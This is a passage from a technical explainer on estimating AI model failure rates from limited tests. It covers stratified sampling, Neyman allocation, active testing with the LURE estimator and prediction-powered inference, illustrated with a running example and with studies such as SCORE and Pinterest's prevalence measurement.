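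### SCORE: random sampling followed by practical limits

The SCORE program, a much larger project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that the program randomly sampled papers published between 2009 and 2018 rather than selecting them by forecast. Claims came from 3,900 papers, of which 1,500 were eligible for replication. Researchers started replicating 198 of these and finished 164. By the most common criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated.

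The final 164 were not a random sample, because which replications went ahead depended on feasibility, resources and whether a researcher with the right skills was interested. Psychology's share rose from 24.4% of the sampled papers to 35.4% of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14.1% to 9.1%. These shifts probably had little effect on the overall replication rate. Rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across the six fields, and restoring the fields' original shares could change the overall rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

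Reweighting by field cannot correct for selection within a field. If psychologists mostly repeated studies that were cheap to run, and cheap studies replicate at a different rate from expensive ones, the 49% would be off by an unknown amount. Nobody set the chance that a given paper would reach the final stage, so there are no known inclusion probabilities to use as weights. The decision market did have known inclusion probabilities for every study, but it produced too few results from the middle of the ranking.

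SCORE also tested human forecasters. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports two teams' forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. The researchers could check the forecasts against only 37 high-powered replications, about 1% of the papers.

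| Team | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 73% (68% to 76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, gave success rates of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric" in its announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). These match the highest accuracy in each team's range. Picking the best of several results favors the ones that were lucky, so the medians are a better guide to how the forecasters would do on new papers. Even the medians are uncertain, because an accuracy of 73% on 37 studies has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

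These forecasts avoided the inflated accuracy that comes from testing only the highest- and lowest-ranked papers. Practical limits could still have made the 37 studies easier or harder to predict than the rest of the 3,000. SCORE did not compare selection rules, so its results don't show how much higher the accuracy would have been at the extremes.

The program's automated predictors did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues built three AI systems to predict how human experts would rate a claim's replicability (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026). Their methods included artificial prediction markets and models based on features of the papers. The systems matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. An evaluator who checked an AI risk predictor only against expert opinion could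 miss a similar failure to separate risky behaviors from safe ones.

If SCORE had used scores like these to choose which papers to repeat, the top and bottom groups would probably have replicated at similar rates, showing that the scores were useless. Testing only those groups would also have added little bias to the estimate of the overall replication rate, because choosing by a score unrelated to the outcome is much like choosing at random. The human forecasts were informative, so choosing the papers they ranked highest and lowest would have carried a greater risk of bias.

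## Sampling every part of the risk range at random

The decision market gave every study a known chance of selection but used only 2 of its 26 replications on the middle of the ranking. An evaluator with budget left can use stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups, called strata, and tests a random sample from each. If the strata are ranges of risk score, the predictor still guides the testing, but every part of the ranking is sampled.

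### Why a poor predictor cannot bias the estimate

The evaluator works out the failure rate in each stratum and then averages these rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of the pool:

**estimated overall risk = Σ (Nₕ/N) × p̂ₕ**

Here Nₕ is the number of items in stratum h, N is the number in the whole pool, and p̂ₕ is the share of the stratum's tested items that failed. This is the Horvitz-Thompson formula with an inclusion probability of nₕ/Nₕ, where nₕ is the number of tests in the stratum.

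Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests 45 scenarios from the top group, 45 from the bottom and 10 from the middle. The model fails 27 in the top group, none in the bottom and 1 in the middle. The unweighted failure rate is 28%. The stratified estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.1 × 0% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%.

The estimate is unbiased because a random sample from a stratum has, on average, the same failure rate as the whole stratum, and the weighted average of the strata's true rates is the overall risk. This holds even if the scores predict failure poorly. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) make the same point in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* about classifiers that sort social media posts into strata. As long as people judge the sampled posts, an inaccurate or unfair classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

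The evaluator has to choose scenarios at random within every stratum, without favoring those that look most suspicious. Each stratum needs at least one test for the estimate to be unbiased, and at least two for the evaluator to calculate the estimate's margin of error from the results.

### How many tests each stratum should get

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is:

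**variance = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × σₕ²/nₕ**

Here σₕ is the standard deviation of outcomes within the stratum. If a share p of the stratum fails, σₕ is √(p(1 − p)). It is highest when half the items fail, and zero when they all pass or all fail.

Adding one test to a stratum lowers the variance by roughly (Nₕσₕ/(N × nₕ))². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can improve the estimate by moving a test between them. No such move helps once Nₕσₕ/nₕ is the same everywhere, so the best number of tests in each stratum is proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

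**nₕ = n × Nₕσₕ / Σ Nₖσₖ**

Here n is the total number of tests, and the sum runs over all the strata. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman.

| Stratum | Scenarios | Standard deviation | Product | Share of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 0.49 | 49 | 16 |
| Middle | 800 | 0.30 | 240 | 80 |
| Bottom | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 3 |

Rounding leaves one test over, which can go to the middle. The next table compares this allocation with other ways of spending 100 tests.

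| Design | Top | Middle | Bottom | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes only, naive rate | 50 | 0 | 50 | 17 |
| A few tests in the middle | 45 | 10 | 45 | 7.6 |
| Equal numbers | 33 | 34 | 33 | 4.2 |
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 80 | about 10 | 3.5 |
| In proportion to size | 10 | 80 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Neyman allocation | 16 | 81 | 3 | 3.0 |

The extremes-only design's error is nearly all bias, while the error given for the other designs is the standard error. These figures do not account for never testing the same scenario twice, which slightly lowers the error of a simple random sample, to the 3.3 points given earlier.

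Neyman allocation does only slightly better than testing in proportion to size, and not much better than a simple random sample. The gain over simple random sampling is equivalent to about 35 extra tests, and would be larger if the strata differed more. For example, if the upper half of the middle stratum failed 18% of the time and the lower half 2%, treating the halves as separate strata would cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.7.

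A poor predictor makes the estimate only slightly less precise and doesn't bias it. If the scores were pure noise and every stratum failed at 14.1%, the allocation of 16, 81 and 3 tests would have a standard error of 3.8 points. If the ranking were backwards, with 60% failures in the bottom stratum and 1% in the top, the standard error would be 3.9 points.

### Do random tests in the middle waste the budget?

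Testing the middle of the risk range is worth the money, even though nine out of ten tests there end in a pass. The middle contains 80 of the pool's 141 failures, and almost all of the evaluator's uncertainty about overall risk comes from there.

Moving just ten tests to the middle cuts the typical error from about 17 points to 7.6. A formula in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows how far this design still is from the best one:

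**variance / lowest possible variance = Σ (optimal share of tests)² / (actual share of tests)**

With 45 tests at the bottom of the risk range, 10 in the middle and 45 at the top, the ratio is 6.5, so the 100 tests are worth about 15 well-placed ones. They are worth about 21 tests chosen at random from the whole pool, while testing the extremes alone is worth only four to five. Adding one test in the middle would lower the variance over 400 times as much as removing one from the top would raise it.

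With only ten tests in the middle, each one stands for 80 scenarios, so each failure adds 8 points to the estimate. There is about a 35% chance that none of the ten fail, which would make the estimate about 6%. Ten passes would still help limit the plausible range, because the chance of getting them would be below 5% if more than about 26% of the middle failed. Taking the rates at the extremes as known, this would put the overall risk below about 27%, whereas with no tests in the middle it could be as high as 86%.

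Tests for the middle group are best taken from the bottom group. With 50 tests at the top, 48 in the middle and 2 at the bottom, the evaluator would find about 35 failures on average, compared with 30.5 when testing only the extremes, and would estimate overall risk with a standard error of 3.6 points. Comparing the top with the middle would also show clearly that the predictor works. But two tests at the bottom are too few to reveal a cluster of failures among the supposedly safest scenarios, so an evaluator worried about that could leave 10 or 20 tests there.

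The objection is stronger when the evaluator only wants to find failures for developers to fix. The evaluator could then run all 100 tests on the top group, and would find 60 failures.

### Allocating tests without knowing the failure rates

Neyman allocation depends on each stratum's standard deviation, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) argues that Neyman allocation is generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating those standard deviations would take many labels. The paper instead allocates labels in proportion to stratum size.

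For pass/fail outcomes, though, a rough guess is often enough. An evaluator who guessed that 50% of the middle would fail, when the true figure is 10%, would put about 87 tests there instead of 80 and raise the variance by only 4%. Guessing too low is worse. A guess of 1% would put only 57 tests in the middle and raise the variance by 21%.

Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot in which the evaluator labels a fixed number of items in every stratum, estimates the standard deviations, and uses them to allocate the remaining labels. Wei and colleagues also add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum's pilot results, so that a stratum with no failures in the pilot still gets some of the later tests. Each stratum needs its own pilot sample, so having too many strata makes the pilot wasteful. *TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids a separate pilot by updating the allocation as results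 arrive.

Researchers disagree about how much the allocation matters. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) studied evaluations in which people code a sample of documents and a model predicts the codes for all of them. Stratifying by the model's predictions reduced the variance by about 20% compared with simple random sampling, but optimal allocation reduced it only slightly more. In the running example, proportional allocation similarly reduces the variance by 20%, and Neyman allocation reduces it by 26%. Optimal allocation can help more if an easily obtained signal separates items with nearly certain outcomes from items with mixed ones.

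### Using a smaller model's uncertainty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, get such a signal from a surrogate model. Their method estimates a target model's error rate on a benchmark in four steps:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The researchers group answers with the same meaning and calculate the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It is zero if all ten agree.
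2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The rest form four strata of equal size, from low entropy to high.
3. For each question, the researchers find the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group. The average of these shares in a stratum, p, takes the place of the unknown success rate, and each stratum gets tests in proportion to Nₕ × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).
4. They test the target model on a random sample from each stratum and combine the results with the stratified formula.

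The added 0.75 keeps apparently safe questions in the sample. In the zero-entropy stratum, p is exactly 1, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman allocation without the added constant would assign no tests. The evaluator would then miss any questions there that the surrogate always answers in the same wrong way, or that only the target gets wrong. Because √(p(1 − p)) can't exceed 0.5, adding 0.75 makes questions in this stratum at least 60% as likely to be tested as those in any other, apart from rounding. The method also requires at least one test per stratum.

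Liu and colleagues tried the method on four benchmarks for which they knew the target's result on every question. They repeated the sampling 3,000 times for each number of tests and calculated the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true error rate. With 70 tests, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of simple random sampling, so its typical error was up to about 15% smaller. They also calculated how many tests each approach needed for the same accuracy.

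| Benchmark | Questions | Surrogate and target | Random tests | Stratified tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

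The average saving was 22.9%. Liu and colleagues also tried semantic entropy with LURE, an estimator that weights each test individually, but this combination did no better than random sampling.

They compared several allocation rules on MMLU-Redux, using the same strata for each, to separate the effect of the allocation from the effect of the strata. The figures are averages over budgets of 50 to 800 tests.

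| Allocation | Mean squared error relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 90.9% |
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' rule | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Here the allocation contributed about as much as the stratification. Smaller differences in these experiments may be noise. At a budget of 100 tests, their rule scored 80.7% and the theoretical optimum 85.7% (lower is better), but no allocation should beat the optimum by that much. With 3,000 repetitions, each such score has a random error of roughly 3 percentage points. Their finding that five strata (average 83.7%) worked better than three (85.8%) or eight (85.5%) may also be noise.

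The benchmarks all have answers a program can check, and the failures are wrong answers rather than unsafe behavior. Liu and colleagues say that open-ended tasks remain difficult because grading errors can hide errors in the estimate. The method also needs a surrogate that costs much less to run than the target but does poorly on the same questions. A surrogate that refuses a dangerous request ten times out of ten may be little help in predicting whether the target will refuse it. In that case, the stratified estimate would still be unbiased but might be no more precise than one from a simple random sample.

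### Measuring the predictor with the same tests

A stratified sample can also give sound estimates of the predictor's quality. Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests 20 scenarios from the top group, 60 from the middle and 20 from the bottom. This design estimates overall risk with a standard error of 3.3 points. A typical result would be 12 failures in the top group, 6 in the middle and 0 in the bottom. Each test in the top and bottom groups represents 5 scenarios, and each test in the middle represents 13.3. The estimated numbers of failures across all scenarios are therefore 60, 80 and 0, which gives an estimated recall of 60/140, or about 43%.

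| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 67% | 43% | 43% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

To calculate the AUC, the evaluator compares every tested failure with every tested pass and weights each pair by the product of its two weights. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, a study of statistical methods for medical tests, found that ignoring this kind of sampling can severely bias the AUC and that weighting by inclusion probability corrects the bias.

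The weighted recall still depends on how many tests in the middle of the risk range happen to fail, but it varies less with 60 tests there than with the 20 in the earlier example.

Calibration is simpler, because the evaluator can compare predictions with results inside each stratum. The earlier predictor gave every middle scenario a 30% chance of failing. With 60 tests there, the evaluator would expect 18 failures and see about 6, which is clear evidence of a problem. Ten tests would be too few, because the evaluator would expect 3 failures but have a 15% chance of seeing 1 or none even if the forecast were right.

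Recall matters most when developers use a cheap filter to choose which conversations a more expensive model classifies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that might undermine users' independent judgment. A filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded 78.4% of the conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. To check the filter, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 sampled conversations, including those the filter discarded. The filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated as moderate or severe cases.

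In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a similar check to count the Texas police crash reports that mention a pregnancy. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of about 5 million reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed. Rafe and Das estimated the model's errors from a stratified sample that people checked. After correcting for these errors and the missed reports, they put the total at 5,467.

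### How social media platforms measure harmful content

Platforms have to estimate how much harmful content remains after moderation, and already have classifiers that score posts for risk. Wei and colleagues studied this problem because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. They argue platforms should report precision and recall instead. In a dataset of 1.7 million news comments, most of them harmless, a simple keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

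They then estimated how often personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities. A classifier divided each community's comments into eight strata of equal size, and the researchers labeled 50 comments from each stratum. The estimated rates ranged from 1.5% in r/legaladvice to 7.0% in r/politics. They calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to estimate each rate to within a fifth of its value. The classifier had been trained on a different Reddit community, so it did not need to fit the new ones perfectly to reduce the number of labels needed.

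*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises smoothly with its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so there are no separate strata. Like the 0.75 in Liu and colleagues' rule, the constant gives even the items with the lowest scores some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection.

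Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as when Pinterest chose items by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show the effect on accuracy. In a population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the rules, using the score with 10,000 labels narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Getting an interval that narrow without the score would take over three times as many labels.

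They also made the simulated risk score worse at separating violations from harmless content. The confidence interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and by 63% with severe deterioration, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval more. When they raised the score to the fourth power, so that the sample consisted overwhelmingly of high-scoring items, the interval became 2.9 times as wide. This happens because a violation with a low score then rarely enters the sample, but has an enormous weight when it does.

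Weighting does not correct mistakes in the labels. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, the measured rate is about twice the true one. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample, chosen with the same probabilities, to estimate the model's error rates. An AI evaluator who grades with a language model needs a similar check, especially in strata with few tests. In the running example with ten tests in the middle, wrongly grading one pass as a failure would add 8 points to the estimate of overall risk.

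## Choosing tests adaptively and weighting the results

Stratified sampling gives every item in a stratum the same chance of selection. An evaluator can instead set a separate probability for each item and revise the probabilities after every result. This can reduce the number of tests needed, but the evaluator has to draw the items at random, record the probability of each draw and weight the results accordingly.

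### Training a predictor and measuring a model

Active learning is a way to train a predictor when labels, such as test results, are expensive. The developer labels the examples that should improve the predictor most, often those with the least certain predictions. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) adapts this idea to measurement. The model under evaluation stays fixed, and the evaluator picks the tests that should give the most accurate estimate of its performance.

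Scenarios chosen to improve a predictor make a biased test set. Suppose the predictor in the running example gives the three groups their true failure rates of 60%, 10% and 1%, and the evaluator tries to improve it by testing the 100 scenarios with predictions closest to 50%. All 100 come from the 60% group, and 60 fail. The naive failure rate is therefore 60%, more than four times the true rate of 14.1%.

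The predictor also looks worse than it is. All the tested scenarios have the same score, so the measured AUC is 0.5, compared with 0.72 for the whole pool and 0.85 for the extremes. With finer scores the AUC would not fall as far, but choosing uncertain cases would still remove the easy comparisons. The same problem arises when people review only the answers a language model is least confident about. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this confidence-guided review determines which answers people check, so the reviewed answers cannot represent the rest.

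This bias can be harmless in training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that it can even help neural networks trained on little data to generalize. The bias has no such benefit in measurement.

Training a predictor and estimating overall risk also require different test scenarios. If a model fails a scenario at random on half its runs, further tests of that scenario do little to improve a predictor, and active learning methods often avoid such cases. An evaluator estimating overall risk needs to include them because their failures add to the total. Kossen and colleagues found that a selection rule popular in active learning worked less well for testing than favoring cases with uncertain predictions.

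### The active-testing procedure

Active testing relies on a surrogate model to predict the target model's loss on each item. Loss is a number that measures how badly the model did. For a pass/fail test, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so the expected loss is the predicted probability of failure. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a surrogate and use it to predict the loss on every item in the pool.
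2. Give each untested item a selection probability proportional to its predicted loss.
3. Draw one item at random with these probabilities, test it, and record the result and the item's probability.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the results so far, if this is affordable, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, calculate a weighted average of the results.

The reason for favoring high losses is clearest if the evaluator knows exactly which scenarios will fail, though a real surrogate can only approximate that knowledge. If the evaluator drew only from the 141 failing scenarios, each would have a 1 in 141 chance of being drawn first. Weighting the result by 1/1,000 divided by 1/141 gives 14.1%, so a single test would produce the exact answer.

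### The LURE estimator

For step 5, Kossen and colleagues use the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, from the paper by Farquhar and colleagues:

**estimated risk = (1/M) × Σ vₘyₘ**

**vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]**

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of tests, and m is a test's position in the sequence. The loss on test m is yₘ, its weight is vₘ, and qₘ is the probability of drawing that item at that step. Before test m, N − m + 1 items remain untested, so uniform sampling would draw each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). An item drawn with that probability gets a weight of 1. The weight is lower if the surrogate made the item more likely to be drawn, and higher if it made the item less likely to be drawn.

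The formula must account for the evaluator never testing an item twice. At each step, the losses already observed are a known part of the pool's total. The new item's loss, divided by the probability of drawing that item, estimates the total for all items untested before that draw. The sum of these two parts gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's risk. LURE averages these estimates over all M steps, giving somewhat more influence to later ones so that an item's average weight does not depend on when the evaluator drew it.

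The earlier pool of three scenarios illustrates the formula. A and B would fail and C would pass, so the true failure rate is 2/3. The evaluator draws two scenarios. In the first draw, A has a probability of 1/2, and B and C have 1/4 each. The two remaining scenarios keep their relative probabilities in the second draw.

| Order | Chance of this order | Weights | LURE estimate | Unweighted rate |
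|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| A, C | 1/4 | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| B, A | 1/6 | 1.17, 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| B, C | 1/12 | 1.17, 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| C, A | 1/6 | 1.17, 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C, B | 1/12 | 1.17, 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Multiplying each LURE estimate by the chance of its order and adding the products gives exactly 2/3. The unweighted rates average 0.71.

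### Why the evaluator cannot just take the top of the ranking

LURE is unbiased only if every untested item has some chance of selection at every step. If the evaluator never draws from some fixed set of items, Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is too low by those items' total loss divided by N. In the running example, leaving out the middle gives an average estimate of 6.1%, the same as with the Horvitz-Thompson formula.

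An evaluator who always tests the highest-ranked remaining item gives that item a probability of 1 and every other item a probability of 0. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to change this rule. The evaluator can use a softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are more likely to be drawn but every item has some chance. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick an item uniformly at random a small share of the time and test the highest-ranked one otherwise.

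A positive probability removes the bias but does not guarantee a useful estimate. The next table compares four ways to draw 100 scenarios in the running example, assuming the predicted failure rate for each group is correct.

| How the evaluator draws | Failures found | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 14 | 3.5 |
| Top of the ranking 90% of the time, at random 10% | 55 | 11 |
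| In proportion to the predicted failure rate | 29 | 3.5 |
| In proportion to its square root | 20 | 3.1 |

In the second design, only about ten tests are random, and each failure among them adds 9 or 10 points to the estimate. The design finds many failures but measures overall risk about as well as ten random tests would.

The third design follows step 2 of active testing, but its estimate is no more accurate than that of a random sample. When the evaluator knows only each item's failure probability pᵢ, the variance of one weighted draw is (1/N²) × Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ), minus the square of the overall risk. The sum is the same whether the sampling probabilities qᵢ are all equal or proportional to pᵢ. Favoring risky items in this way improves accuracy when the surrogate closely predicts the size of each loss, but a 60% chance of failure leaves the outcome of a single scenario very uncertain. The evaluator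 does find twice as many failures for the same accuracy, which may be reason enough to use the method.

### Surrogates that make different mistakes

Kossen and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. With groups of neural networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one, CIFAR-100.

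The choice of surrogate mattered in an experiment with a network trained on only 250 images. Using the network's own uncertainty to select the tests did worse than random testing, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes and those images were rarely drawn. A random forest, a simpler kind of model that combines many decision trees, gave the best results on the same task. It could help find the network's mistakes without being more accurate, because its own mistakes were different. An AI evaluator who asks a model to predict its own failures will likewise tend to miss the mistakes the model is confident about.

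### Estimates that rely on the surrogate's predictions

An evaluator can also use the surrogate to fill in the missing results. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) trains a surrogate on the tests done so far and averages its predicted loss over the whole pool. This approach does not weight individual tests, so the evaluator can choose items without randomness. A better surrogate also improves the predictions for every item, whereas a badly chosen probability early in a LURE evaluation continues to affect the weights.

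On three image datasets, the surrogates already had plenty of training data, so the researchers did not update them during testing. The method's estimates used no test labels, yet they were much closer to the truth than LURE estimates based on up to 50 labels.

However, the surrogate's errors directly affect the result. The badly calibrated predictor from earlier gives the middle scenarios a 30% chance of failure when the true rate is 10%. Averaging its predictions over the pool gives an overall risk of 30.1%. Tests at the extremes would confirm its predictions there and give no reason to change the ones in the middle.

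Kossen and colleagues saw a similar problem with a handwritten-digit classifier trained without any sevens. Both LURE and the surrogate-based method did poorly unless the researchers retrained the surrogate on test results that included sevens. With retraining, the surrogate-based method was more accurate than LURE. Nearly all of the surrogate-based method's error in this experiment came from imperfect training of the surrogate.

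### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every test takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. Berrada and colleagues therefore put a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate afterward. They tested this on four text-classification tasks, such as recognizing hate speech or judging whether a film review was positive, with two sizes of Llama 2 as targets and surrogates.

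Their LURE estimates had a squared error 32% lower than random testing, taking the median over tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. That makes the typical error about 18% smaller. Surrogate-based estimates were mostly much worse than LURE, as expected with such a crude surrogate. LURE's advantage over random testing shrank on MMLU, a harder test of academic knowledge, and disappeared for one target model. On MMLU, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from another family, was a particularly good surrogate for Llama.

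An evaluator who runs active testing once also needs to know how far to trust the answer. Berrada and colleagues estimate the likely error by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of this error contained the true value 88% of the time. For most runs, coverage rose to around 94% after the first 100 tests. These figures do not measure how often an interval for the failure rate itself would contain the true rate. The resampling also treats the draws as independent, which they are not, and has no theoretical guarantee.

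Active testing clearly failed in one case, where the larger Llama model was a poor surrogate for evaluating itself on SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest loss were mislabeled. Performance recovered after they removed the 136 reviews with the highest losses, 67% of which were mislabeled.

Wrong labels distort the estimate so much because the target and surrogate can both be confident in the right answer. The surrogate then predicts almost no loss, so the item has a tiny chance of being selected. If the evaluator does select it, the wrong label produces a large loss, which LURE multiplies by a large weight. In the running example, if items are drawn in proportion to their predicted failure rates and the grader mistakes one pass in the bottom group for a failure, the estimated overall risk rises by about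 13 points.

### When one test dominates the estimate

A correct result can cause the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 80 failing scenarios in the middle look harmless, and the surrogate gives each a 1% chance of failure instead of 10%. In about 85% of evaluations with 100 tests, the evaluator draws none of them, and the estimates center on roughly 12%. Each one the evaluator does draw adds about 13 points to the estimate. The estimator is still unbiased, but its typical error rises to about 6 points, nearly twice that of random testing.

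Liu and colleagues blame such mismatches for LURE's failure to beat random sampling on tasks where models write out their answers. They first measured the surrogate's uncertainty by the probabilities of individual words and word fragments. That version failed partly because a surrogate that phrases the same answer in many ways looks uncertain even when it is not. LURE still did not beat random sampling after they switched to semantic entropy, so they concluded that the weights themselves were at fault.

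These results may be compatible with those of Berrada and colleagues, whose classification tasks used a loss that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. A surrogate can predict part of that variation. Liu and colleagues counted answers only as right or wrong, and with that scoring, favoring likely failures gains little even if the surrogate is accurate.

The studies also differ in how they summarize errors over repeated runs, with Berrada and colleagues reporting the median squared error and Liu and colleagues the mean. With the 20 harmless-looking scenarios, the 15% of evaluations that go badly wrong would barely affect the median. An evaluator gets only one run, which may not be typical, so the mean is the safer measure.

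### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can use predictions to improve an estimate without trusting them. In prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the evaluator averages the predictions for the whole pool and then subtracts their average error, measured on a random sample of tested items:

**estimated risk = average prediction in the pool − average of (prediction − outcome) in the sample**

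The badly calibrated predictor again puts overall risk at 30.1%. In a random sample of 100 scenarios, about 80 come from the middle, where the predictions are 20 points too high. The average error is therefore about 16 points, and subtracting it brings the estimate back to 14.1%. The standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for simply counting the failures. The gain is small because even good predictions leave most of the uncertainty about whether a given scenario will produce a failure. If the predictions were nearly always right, the errors would vary little and the estimate would be far more precise.

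Poor predictions can make the result less precise than the plain failure rate. A later version lets the evaluator multiply the predictions by a weight, usually written λ. At λ = 0 the method ignores the predictions, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased, and a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than it would be without predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this version to combine automatic scores with human judgments.

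### Why results from the extremes give the wrong correction

The correction depends on the tested items having the same average error as the pool. In their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. Testing only the behaviors predicted to be riskiest and safest breaks this assumption.

With 50 tests from the top group and 50 from the bottom, the badly calibrated predictor's average error is zero, because its predictions in those groups match the true rates. The evaluator therefore subtracts nothing and reports 30.1%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 37%, well above the true rate of 14.1%. A predictor that was also right about the middle would produce the same test results and a correct estimate, so the evaluator can't tell from the data which kind of predictor they have.

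The correction can also make a nearly correct estimate worse. Suppose another predictor gives the top group an 80% chance of failure but is correct about the other groups. Its average prediction is 16.1%, only 2 points too high. In tests of the extremes, its average error is 10 points, because half the tests come from the group it gets wrong. Subtracting those 10 points lowers the estimate to 6.1%.

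Inverse-probability weighting fixes this second case by applying the correction only to the share of the pool that the top group represents. It doesn't help in the first case because no scenarios in the middle were tested, so the weighted estimate for those 800 scenarios is just the predictor's forecast, as in a surrogate-based estimate.

### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the correction with unequal selection probabilities. For a failure rate, their estimator is:

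**estimated risk = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]**

Here fᵢ is the prediction for item i, yᵢ is its outcome, πᵢ is its inclusion probability, and ξᵢ is 1 if the evaluator tests it and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the whole pool. Every item contributes its prediction, and a tested item also contributes its prediction error, weighted to represent similar untested items. If all the inclusion probabilities are equal, the estimator is essentially prediction-powered inference. If every prediction is zero, it is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

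In active inference, the best inclusion probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, which leads to different choices from LURE's. An item with a 99% predicted chance of failure has a high expected loss, so it would be among the items active testing is most likely to select. Active inference would seldom test it, because the prediction is probably right and the formula already counts the item as a near-certain failure. When predictions match true failure rates, the best probabilities match Neyman allocation, so active inference would also use about 80 of the 100 tests in the running example on the middle.

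In experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, Zrnic and Candès's method sometimes needed over 80% fewer labels than a method that uses no predictions, so part of the reduction comes from using predictions and the rest from choosing which items to label.

### Protecting the estimate from overconfident predictions

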